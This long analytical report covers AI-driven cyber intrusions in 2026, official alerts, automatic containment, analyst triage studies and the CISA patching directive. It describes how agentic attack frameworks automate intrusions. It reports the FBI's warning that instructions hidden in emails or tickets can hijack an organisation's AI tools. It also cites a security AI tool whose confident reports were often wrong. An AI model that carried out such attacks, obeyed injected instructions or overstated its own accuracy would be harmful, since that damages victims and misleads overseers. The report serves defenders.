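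Evidence of the directive's effect is so far indirect and discouraging. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, examined a separate requirement that agencies list networked devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment. Two years after the deadline, 15 of 22 agencies had an inventory and only seven met all the requirements. Agencies blamed technical limits, scarce resources and competing priorities. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that over 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in another CISA directive, on cloud security. The inspector general who found this also concluded that CISA has no power to make agencies comply with its binding directives.

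## The AI-run intrusions of autumn 2026

The attacker in the FortiGate campaign had to ask language models for help during the attacks, and moved on when a network differed from the plan. By the autumn of 2026, free software could do much of that coordination. ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, various kinds of intruders had used it in real attacks since at least August.

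ARTEX is one of the agentic offensive frameworks that the NCSC linked to the falling cost of attacks. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the operator of such a framework sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the tools for each step, reads the results and chooses the next move. It can do this against many targets at once. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one from an outside supplier. Attacker-controlled ARTEX servers most often used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and showed no obvious safeguards against this use. Account bans by American AI companies would therefore have missed much of this activity.

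The developer said the tool was for authorised testing and withdrew it from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. By then others had copied it, and modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation.

### The first campaigns

LeMagIT's *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (2026) places the start of the wave of AI-run intrusions in Asia in September. In South Korea, attackers seeking money used ARTEX against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports an Amazon study of groups linked to China that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to search for more, so their victims paid for the AI.

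State hackers also used ARTEX. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used it in an attack on ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. The group's AI agents tried to log in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas that customers rent within a shared cloud service. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China. The Hacker News reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine of them.

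Two versions of the FBI's alert describe the ConnectWise attack differently. In the document of 13 November, the attack "enabled access" to the 2,250 tenants. The text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced six days later has "attempted sign-ins" instead, which matches Microsoft's account. If the second wording is correct, nobody outside the investigation knows how many tenants the attackers entered, and the number could be far below 2,250.

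### Four official alerts

The FBI's alert was the first of four warnings in about three weeks. Britain's NCSC followed on 24 November with a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 30 November, named ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and three similar tools. On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. Both US agencies write "super intelligence" where others write AI. Skinner traces this to an executive order by the Trump administration, so the phrase is not a judgement of the tools' capability.

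| Alert | What the agency observed | Sectors | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 13 November | ARTEX attacks worldwide since at least August | Ten, including finance, government, defence, energy and healthcare | The total number of incidents |
| NCSC, 24 November | "A marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September | "Multiple sectors" | The size of the rise |
| CISA, 30 November | "Numerous" US incidents to which it had responded | Federal, state, local and tribal government; critical infrastructure | The number of incidents, and how many were actual break-ins |
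| FBI, 5 December | Campaigns worldwide since at least October, using ARTEX and similar tools | Critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement | Victims, culprits and the number of incidents |

The alerts are weak evidence of the attacks' scale because they don't give total numbers of victims, which the agencies had reasons to withhold. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to tell a reporter how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. The alerts are more informative about how the attacks unfold.

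### How agents differ from human intruders

In its December alert, the FBI listed three signs of an AI agent: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of logins discovered during the attack. Italy's national incident response team found that agents adjust a failed request within seconds, while a person has to read the error, work out the cause and try again. They also combine small configuration errors, none of them serious alone, until they have an administrator's powers, so a technician who repairs the most severe flaws first could leave those errors until last.

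The most specific timing is for attacks on cloud systems, some of which took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access (an administrator's level of control). Microsoft reported this for several of the attacks that followed the ConnectWise compromise. The FBI repeated the figure in its November alert, but cited the same source for it as for the ConnectWise compromise, so the FBI's figure is not an independent measurement. Greig reports that Canadian officials gave the same limit for incidents they had dealt with.

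Three hours is longer than the two hours that the defender in the earlier invented example needed to detect an intruder, decide what to do and contain the damage, so an analyst who is on duty and has permission to act might still contain the attack in time. But the three hours start when the attacker picks a target, before there is anything to detect, so the defender has less than three hours after the first alert. At night or at a weekend, a small organisation may have nobody watching.

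Agents also search more thoroughly than human intruders, who have limited time and concentrate on the systems most likely to be worth the effort. Organisations had relied on intruders' lack of time, often without knowing it. The FBI found that ARTEX was particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications that individual departments had built for themselves. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

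A small group can run several intrusions at once because the software does the time-consuming searching and testing. The FBI judges that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill carry out complex attacks, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that many operators did not understand the networks they were robbing.

### Familiar weaknesses and human operators

CISA found that the frameworks change neither the techniques intruders use nor the flaws they target, and the NCSC reached the same conclusion. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) lists weaknesses the NCSC saw, including logins that programmers had left in stored code, missing or default passwords, and badly configured cloud systems. An administrator can correct all of these before an attack, and the corrections work however fast the attack is.

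At least one case may not fit this pattern. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers who broke into several Asian universities had apparently used Cairn, another of the frameworks, to discover a flaw that was not publicly known. Prompt patching cannot protect against such a flaw until the maker has written a patch. The agencies' finding describes most of the attacks they saw, but the tools may be capable of more.

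People also remained in charge. In the campaigns documented by early December, they chose the targets and supervised the attacks. How much else they did varied widely, as three servers that attackers had left exposed make clear. The security company TrendAI examined all three, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the results:

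- On one server, the open-source framework CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, which covered everything from the first search to the theft of data and a written report.
- On another, a person led the attacks and used a language model to plan them and to develop tools faster. This campaign lasted 24 days. In one intrusion, the attacker took land and business records from a mapping server that still had its default login.
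- The operator of the remaining server was experienced and used AI only to write tools and scripts. That person ran at least six campaigns between January and October, mostly against exposed VPN devices and business servers.

All three attacks involved AI, but only the CyberStrikeAI operation was largely automatic. TrendAI's researchers concluded that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

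Some defences worked even after the agents were inside a network. According to the FBI's November alert, endpoint protection (security software on individual computers) blocked attempts to spread to domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts across a company network. The agents also listed machines that lacked such software, so protecting only part of a network may direct the intruder to the rest.

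### Noisy traffic and late reactions

The NCSC believes the present frameworks are noisy, and therefore easy to detect, because they are thorough. An agent that tries everything sends many requests, often in sudden bursts, which a patient human intruder would not do.

Detection alone does not stop the intruder, though. The FBI agreed that ARTEX's traffic may set off alerts, but warned that the attack can reach its goal before defenders coordinate a response. In the race model, detection time falls while the time for a human decision stays the same. The FBI therefore called in its December alert for software that automatically cancels stolen logins and isolates machines.

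Italy's response team was less reassuring about the traffic. It said that each action by an agent looks like an ordinary request from a user or a program, and that the context gives it away, such as where the requests come from, how often they arrive and in what order. This is compatible with the NCSC's view if the noise lies in the total and not in any single request. An analyst may see nothing odd in one record, but software that counts requests across the whole network would detect the burst. Many organisations do not collect records from their firewalls, which leaves such software with fewer requests to count.

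Intruders are even harder to detect when they use machine credentials, the keys and service accounts that programs use to log in to each other. The FBI noted that intruders hijack these credentials instead of installing malicious software because the resulting activity blends into normal business.

### Switzerland, Japan and the European Commission

Switzerland has published the clearest count of these attacks. On 26 November the director of its cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of which had succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes suppliers of electricity and drinking water, and two of those three succeeded. The Hacker News reports that they caused no major disruption. The agency did not name the victims, the attackers or the tools.

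The sample is too unreliable to establish a success rate of four in five attempts, which would be alarming. Small and medium-sized companies were among the victims, and they came forward voluntarily. A company that has lost control of its systems has more reason to call the authorities than one whose firewall blocked an agent, and the second company may never learn that an AI agent was involved. In its first notice, on 24 November, the agency described a compromise in every case known at that point. The count changed within two days, and the agency did not explain the later figure.

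Greig reports that attacks with ARTEX on financial institutions caused a national scandal in Japan. The separate CyberStrikeAI operation took place in October. In a short period, its agents examined at least 19 organisations that TrendAI could identify, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. The researchers called this "validation activity", meaning tests of whether a suspected weakness is real. The count includes every identified organisation that the agents tested, and some may have kept them out.

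The European Commission case raises a different problem, which is how to separate the damage done by an attacker from the disruption caused by the defence. The Commission detected the first signs of the attack on 22 October. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. But the Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, and it did not disclose how much of the disruption came from that decision. Shutting down payroll for a week may be a reasonable way to stop a theft, or it may be a sign that staff had no narrower way to contain the intruder.

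A spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools but did not confirm which ones. The link to ARTEX comes from an EU official who spoke to POLITICO, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that this was the first AI-assisted attack the EU had reported. Earlier ones may have gone unrecognised because nobody knew what to look for.

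### How large was the wave?

British officials made two statements that seem to conflict but can both be true. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts still had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Martin's statement concerns attacks on software flaws, whereas many of the intrusions behind the NCSC's statement relied on leaked logins and poor configuration. Investigators may also have recognised the earlier attacks as AI-run only in November, once they knew how the frameworks behave.

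Publicity could also have raised the numbers. All five Swiss cases reached the authorities within a few days, in the same week as the official warning. An organisation that has just read such a warning is more likely to look for signs of AI in its own records and to report what it finds.

Counting the tools is a poor way to estimate the number of attacks. The FBI's November alert cites researchers who had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the pages from which an operator controls the software, open to the public internet in early November. The Hacker News reports 8,427, but that figure covers all consoles that appeared in data gathered between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the software, so the withdrawal did not stop its spread. But security researchers and authorised testers also run consoles, and nobody has published the share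 that belongs to attackers. Both counts omit consoles on private networks. The Swiss agency's finding that the number of freely reachable AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October has the same weakness.

Firms that help victims after a break-in told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. This comparison covers breaches of every kind, so it does not depend on anyone recognising an AI agent. But it does not show how many of the additional breaches involved one, and the firms benefit from demand for their services. Greig also lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but CISA did not connect any of them by name to the frameworks.

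A real increase is the most likely explanation, since agencies in several countries and private response firms reported more attacks in the same few weeks. Its size is unknown. No published statistics separate attacks that AI made possible from those the same people would have carried out without it.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment from November 2026, considers how the threat will develop up to 2028. The assessors combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders can check only part of their evidence. In its annual report, launched the same month, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Martin reports that the agency also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in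 their cyber operations by then. The NCSC worded the headline of its announcement, *Cyber chief*, less cautiously, describing the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

The ransomware forecast is narrower than that headline. AI agents had already broken into two Swiss infrastructure operators by the end of November, without causing major disruption. Ransomware is more dangerous because it can make the victim's computers unusable. The NCSC has also been too cautious before in predicting how soon a fully automated attack would take place.

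The NCSC believes that defenders will keep the "structural advantage" in the longer term, provided there is investment, because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The British government has begun to use its advantage as a defender by searching its own networks with advanced AI models. It found Project DROMOS, a pilot planned to last four weeks, useful enough to extend to live systems, where the project uncovered hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical. Staff then have to decide which problems are real and fix them before an intruder's AI agent finds them.

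## Automatic containment and the limits of human response

On 5 December 2026 the FBI advised organisations to let software cancel stolen logins and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review the result afterwards. In most security teams, an analyst decides before anything is contained. Five days earlier CISA had proposed a smaller change, telling organisations to approve and test containment steps before an attack and to decide in advance who may carry them out. A person would still act, but would not need to ask permission first. Whether that is enough depends on how long people take to act and how much time intruders leave them.

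### Where an analyst's time goes

The people who watch alerts usually work in a security operations centre. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, large companies' monitoring systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of records a day. Detection rules turn a tiny fraction of these into alerts, and software then filters, ranks and groups them. Tier 1 analysts make the first check, Tier 2 analysts investigate what looks serious, and Tier 3 specialists search for hidden intruders.

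Suppose an alert shows that an employee's account has logged in from an unfamiliar country. The alert waits until a Tier 1 analyst is free to check whether the employee is travelling. If the employee is not, the case waits for a Tier 2 analyst to look at what the account did after the login. That analyst may then need the agreement of whoever runs the affected system, who may be asleep. Someone disables the account only after all these steps, and the analyst then writes up the case.

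There is no standard way to measure the work of handling an alert. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, relies on practitioners' experience and assumes that 20% of the effort goes on the first check, 50% on analysis and 30% on documentation. It estimates that a minor alert takes ten minutes of work, including three for documentation. Most industry figures are for elapsed time, which includes waiting. Elapsed time matters for stopping an intruder, but the number of analysts a team needs depends on the minutes of work.

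*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the security centre of an internet company with billions of users. After filtering, hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed a person to investigate them. Each took an estimated 10 to 20 minutes, based on a study with ten practitioners. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts a day would require 75 hours of work. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) describes other teams that receive thousands of alerts a day and typically have one to five minutes for each. This is too short for a 15-minute investigation, so these teams must dismiss some alerts without fully investigating them.

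### How fast intruders move

Two security companies publish the most widely quoted timings. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives breakout time. Mandiant measures dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, and handover time, which matters because some criminals specialise in breaking in and leave the ransomware or theft to another group.

| Measure | Start | End | Result for 2025 | Earlier result |
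|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | First access | Intruder reaches another machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | About 48 minutes in 2024 |
| Handover time (Mandiant) | First access by one group | A second group has access | 22 seconds (median) | More than 8 hours in 2022 |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | Intruder's arrival | Someone detects the intruder | 14 days (median) | 11 days in 2024, 146 in 2015 |

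The average breakout time covers only criminal intrusions that spread beyond the first machine, so it leaves out those that defenders stopped there.

The handover takes 22 seconds because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's tools during the first infection, instead of advertising the access for sale. No one searched a network or stole files in those 22 seconds, and the partner can start work whenever it likes. Defenders have lost the hours in which stolen access used to sit on the market. Google Cloud (2026), whose parent company owns Mandiant, argued that the handover makes "human-speed triage obsolete", but defenders may still have time before the second group acts. For this reason, Mandiant advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, although this also gives staff more alerts to check quickly.

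Dwell time measures how long an intrusion goes undetected, and it has little to do with how fast analysts react to an alert. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the recent rise to spies and to North Koreans who work remotely for foreign companies. Both groups try to stay hidden, and their median dwell time was 122 days. In 48% of all cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from outsiders or from the attackers. The attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, so a short dwell time may just mean that the ransom note arrived quickly. Automatic containment would not have helped a victim whose software never raised an alert.

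*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for AI-assisted alert handling, cites IBM's 2025 estimate of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. That figure includes containment time, so it is not comparable with Mandiant's 14 days.

CrowdStrike and Mandiant both take their figures from their work for customers. Mandiant investigates breaches, so its figures are weak evidence about organisations that kept intruders out. Both companies also sell help with responding to attacks, so alarming timings benefit them commercially.

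### How much of the speed comes from AI?

Mandiant attributes the faster handovers to closer cooperation between criminal groups. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant's researchers say an automated process may explain the short interval in many cases, but automatic delivery of malware does not require a language model. The interval had been shrinking since 2023, and Mandiant did not regard breaches in 2025 as the direct result of AI.

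CrowdStrike gives AI a larger role, counting 89% more attacks in 2025 by adversaries who use AI. That figure counts attacks by certain groups, and AI may not have been decisive in each one. It can also rise because established groups adopt AI for routine tasks. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the company's researchers found attackers using AI to improve existing methods rather than invent new ones. One Russian espionage tool with a built-in language model was no more effective than ordinary malware.

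The 29-minute average includes intruders who used AI and intruders who did not, so how much AI contributed to it is unknown. All these measurements predate the AI-run attacks of autumn 2026, so defenders were already short of time before those attacks began, and the case for faster containment does not depend on AI.

### The race with measured times

The table applies the race model to CrowdStrike's timings and the investigation times that Li and colleagues reported for analysts and for their own AI investigator, SherAgent. In the five-minute case, from CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), a criminal group took over an account after a deceptive phone call and began stealing data within that time.

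| Attacker's time | Investigator | Time to investigate | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes (average breakout) | Analyst | 10–20 minutes | 9–19 minutes |
| 29 minutes (average breakout) | AI | Under 4 minutes | More than 25 minutes |
| Under 5 minutes (one data theft) | Analyst | 10–20 minutes | None |
| 27 seconds (fastest breakout) | AI | Under 4 minutes | Probably none |

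Besides the investigation, the response time includes the delay before the alert, the wait for a free analyst, the approval and the containment itself. An analyst can stop an average intruder in time if the alert comes promptly and nobody has to wait for permission. CISA's advice addresses the wait for permission. If the alert sits in a queue for half an hour, it is already too late when the investigation starts.

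The table compares attackers seen by one company with analysts who work at another, so it gives only a rough idea of the margins. The average also doesn't show how fast the quickest attacks are. A defender who fails to stop an intruder from reaching a second machine may still prevent the theft, since that machine is rarely the intruder's target. But even an AI investigator would probably be too slow to stop a 27-second breakout. To stop one, software would have to act on the alert before the investigation.

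### How automatic containment works

An organisation has to choose a trigger, a level of confidence, an action and a way to undo it.

The trigger is the event that sets the software off. *CORTEX* gives the example of two logins to one account from places more than 500 miles apart, with too little time between them for the journey. Someone may have stolen the password, or the employee may have switched on a VPN that makes them appear to be in another city.

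The software therefore scores how likely each alert is to be a real intrusion. It acts at once on alerts that score above a threshold and leaves the rest to an analyst. Some organisations may prefer a mild response to intermediate scores, such as making the user log in again.

To cancel a stolen login, the software has to change the password and also end any open sessions, because a thief who is already logged in may otherwise stay connected. To isolate a machine, the software blocks all its traffic except the connection to the security team, who can then examine the machine remotely.

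Automatic containment actions vary most in how hard they are to undo. An employee who is locked out can prove their identity and be back at work in minutes, but a server that lost its connection halfway through a batch of orders may need hours of repair, even if it was isolated for only five minutes.

The FBI did not recommend automatic action on every kind of evidence. When it published a list of internet addresses that attackers had used, it told organisations to check them before blocking any. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business in December.

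Triggers based on speed have a similar weakness, because honest companies use AI agents too. CrowdStrike found that AI agents on its customers' networks produced 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as manual activity did. A rule that isolates any account behaving like a machine could shut down a customer's own software. An intruder who knows the rule could also trigger it to lock employees out.

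### Choosing the threshold: an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company gets 2,010 alerts a week, of which ten are real intrusions and 2,000 are false alarms. A missed intrusion costs $100,000. A wrong shutdown costs $100 for a laptop, $1,000 for an ordinary server and $20,000 for a critical one. The last three columns show the weekly cost if all the alerts concerned that type of machine.

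| Threshold | Intrusions missed | Wrong shutdowns | Laptops | Ordinary servers | Critical servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 200 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Medium | 1 | 40 | $104,000 | $140,000 | $900,000 |
| High | 4 | 4 | $400,400 | $404,000 | $480,000 |

The cheapest threshold is low for laptops, medium for ordinary servers and high for critical ones. A company that uses one threshold everywhere will either disrupt its critical servers or leave its laptops exposed. Even the medium threshold causes 40 wrong shutdowns while stopping nine intrusions, because false alarms are much more common than attacks.

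Published error rates suggest that this problem is real. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent on alerts from cloud systems. The agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and treated 85 of 319 false alarms as real. That test had more attacks than false alarms, while the invented company has far more false alarms than attacks. At the same error rates, the company would catch nearly all of its ten intrusions but act wrongly on about 533 of its 2,000 false alarms. Around 98% of its shutdowns would be mistakes.

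Human analysts might do no better. According to rough figures cited in *SIR-Bench*, Tier 2 analysts under time pressure catch 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. At those rates, they would make 400 to 600 wrong verdicts a week on the company's alerts. The analysts and the agent worked on different cases, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the figures suggest that a verdict accurate enough to help an analyst may be far too unreliable to justify shutting down a server without human review.

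### The NCSC's objection

In September 2026, Dave Chismon's NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* explained why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

Martin summarises the argument that an attacker's software can detect when it has succeeded, because a break-in works or malware connects to its owner. Such a clear signal suits an AI agent, which can keep trying until it gets one. But defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state". If nothing happens after a firewall change, the change may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

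Mistakes also tend to harm defenders more than attackers. When an attack fails, the attacker usually loses little and the agent tries something else. Defenders work on live systems, where a faulty patch can take down the VPN and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attacker who takes down the company's computers and a botched defence that does the same.

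Containment is politically difficult because the analyst who sees the intrusion often has no authority over the affected system. For example, the finance department may own the payroll server while an outside supplier runs it, and either could object to an analyst's decision to shut it down. Software does not settle who has the authority to make that decision. CISA's advice to identify system owners and approve containment steps in advance addresses this problem without AI.

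### Is the objection decisive?

Chismon's argument is strongest against AI agents that choose their own remedies and weaker against the two actions the FBI named. The NCSC's own framework assesses automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ending one employee's session does well on all five because it affects one person, interrupts their work for a few minutes, rarely stops an essential service, has a known effect and is easy to undo. Isolating a payroll server on payday affects all staff and does much worse by these criteria.

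Waiting is also a decision, and it can do more harm than acting. The European Commission's precautionary shutdown of several services in October suggests that human judgement does not guarantee a narrow response either. If an organisation approves a limited action before any alert, a person has still weighed it and can answer for it.

The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, envisaged agents that may not need human intervention to defend systems. Chismon, who considers such agents too immature for now, advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts.

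In its notice, the FBI also warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails or customer tickets that an organisation's AI tools read. It therefore advises that tools that read untrusted material should not be allowed to change system settings without human validation. An AI investigator that could isolate machines on its own judgement would seem to break this rule, because it reads records that the intruder has partly written, such as file names and commands. An organisation could follow both pieces of advice by using simple fixed rules to trigger containment and AI only to gather evidence for the review.

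### Evidence from analysts who work with AI

The best controlled evidence on that kind of help concerns suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The first group worked without AI. The second saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious listed first. The third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that AI had produced it.

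Bono, who works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, calculated that analysts could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent's help. Under less favourable assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails, the gain was 3.1 times. About four fifths of the gain came from skipping emails that the agent labelled harmless. The analysts had in fact judged every email, so Bono worked out the gains from their answers.

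The agent made no mistakes on the real emails, so Bono planted false verdicts to see whether analysts would notice. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict failed to catch the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI.

The opposite error, calling a harmless email malicious, resembles a wrong shutdown. When the agent made this error, 54% of the analysts' answers agreed with it. Analysts without AI made the same mistake 48% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bono's conclusion that analysts do not simply approve whatever the agent flags may be right, but they still failed to correct about half of its false alarms. The FBI's plan relies on staff to catch the software's errors afterwards. This result suggests that they would miss many, though it is based on only five such emails.

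Li and colleagues studied a working security centre that already used an AI tool to trace attacks to their source. The tool's self-reported success rate was high, but when people checked its reports, only 64.7% were right. The others gave plausible accounts of attacks that did not match the facts. An organisation that trusted the tool's reported confidence and let it decide when to shut down machines would have acted on many incorrect reports.

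Their replacement, SherAgent, has processed 53,849 live alerts for less than ten cents each. Staff checked ten cases a day, 980 in all, and found that over 96% of those investigations had succeeded. In a separate experiment the success rate was 92.2%. A 4% failure rate across all the live alerts would mean more than 2,000 failed investigations. But a failed investigation does less harm than a wrong shutdown, as long as a person decides what to do with the result.

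Neither Bono nor Li and colleagues counted how many intruders automatic shutdowns stopped or how many healthy systems they disrupted. The case for the FBI's advice therefore rests mostly on how fast intruders move compared with human responders, and on how little disruption a wrongly cancelled login causes.

Even after quick containment, someone still has to do the slower work of finding out how the intruder got in. About 40% of the alerts that Li and colleagues studied kept recurring, some for more than a week, which suggests that nobody had found the point of entry. They cite the Toll Group, a logistics company that suffered a ransomware attack in early 2020 and did not identify how the attackers got in. In a second attack that May, intruders took 200 gigabytes of its data.

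## Patching at human speed and the US directive on urgent updates

Isolating a machine stops one intruder, but the flaw that let the intruder in remains until someone installs an update. On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to deal with their most dangerous flaws within three days. The order, *BOD 26-04* (2026), gives AI as one reason, because attackers who use it may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The order does not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies.

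### Four questions and a deadline

Agencies have to answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would a successful attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

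CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, so an agency has to work out only the first. The table condenses the 16 combinations in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

| "Yes" answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days, plus a search for intruders if the flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
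| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is in the catalogue, 60 if it is exposed or automatable, next major upgrade if it only gives total control |
| None | Next major upgrade |

An agency's deadline for fixing a flaw can change with the circumstances. Suppose an agency's public web server has a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control, but nobody has used it yet. The agency has three days to fix it. If it takes the server off the internet, the deadline becomes 60 days. If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline returns to three days and the agency must also look for intruders, even though the server is still off the internet.

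The three days include weekends and holidays, as IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out. According to the patching company Automox, the count starts when CISA lists the flaw or when an agency finds it on one of its own machines, whichever comes first. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that an agency can also comply by disabling the software or disconnecting it from the internet.

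In the most serious cases, staff have to do more than install an update, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable CISA recommends. Within two hours of the listing, an agency works out whether it is affected and assembles a team. During the first day, the team copies evidence from the machines' memory, which a restart would erase, and then installs the patch. It spends the second day looking for signs of an intruder and the third writing a report.

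### How the rules changed

The directive replaced two older ones. The 2019 directive ranked flaws by a severity score and gave agencies 15 days to fix critical ones on internet-facing systems. The 2021 directive created the catalogue and, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), gave almost every new entry the same 14-day deadline, whether the affected machine was a public web server or a printer in a locked office. Neither directive let agencies formally postpone low-risk repairs.

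CISA shortened some deadlines by relaxing others. Its cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, said that only 1% of flaws needed repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tenable traces both figures to an initial analysis at one large agency, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

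Butera was confident that agencies could meet the three-day limit, and said this was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours. The law firm Wiley, however, called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The firm also noted that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes a security executive who wondered who would check the agencies' risk assessments after deep cuts to CISA's staff.

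The deadlines bind agencies only from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Earlier directives have a poor record, and CISA cannot penalise an agency that is late. But FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, will revoke the certification of any company that has not adopted matching rules by 7 March 2027. Under those rules, companies should also assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence to the contrary.

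CISA has already set similar deadlines for individual emergencies. In late October it gave agencies until Thursday the 29th to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that the flaws could let an outsider take over a web server without a password, though the number of successful attacks was unclear.

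### The steps that wait for a person

An update starts when the software's maker learns of a flaw, writes a fix and releases it. The flaw usually also gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Each organisation that uses the software then does the rest of the work.

Staff first need an inventory of the organisation's machines and the software on each. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave?* puts this step first because nobody can patch a system they don't know about. Even CISA has trouble seeing what agencies own. IANS Research says many had blocked the addresses from which CISA scans their networks, and the directive requires them to remove those blocks.

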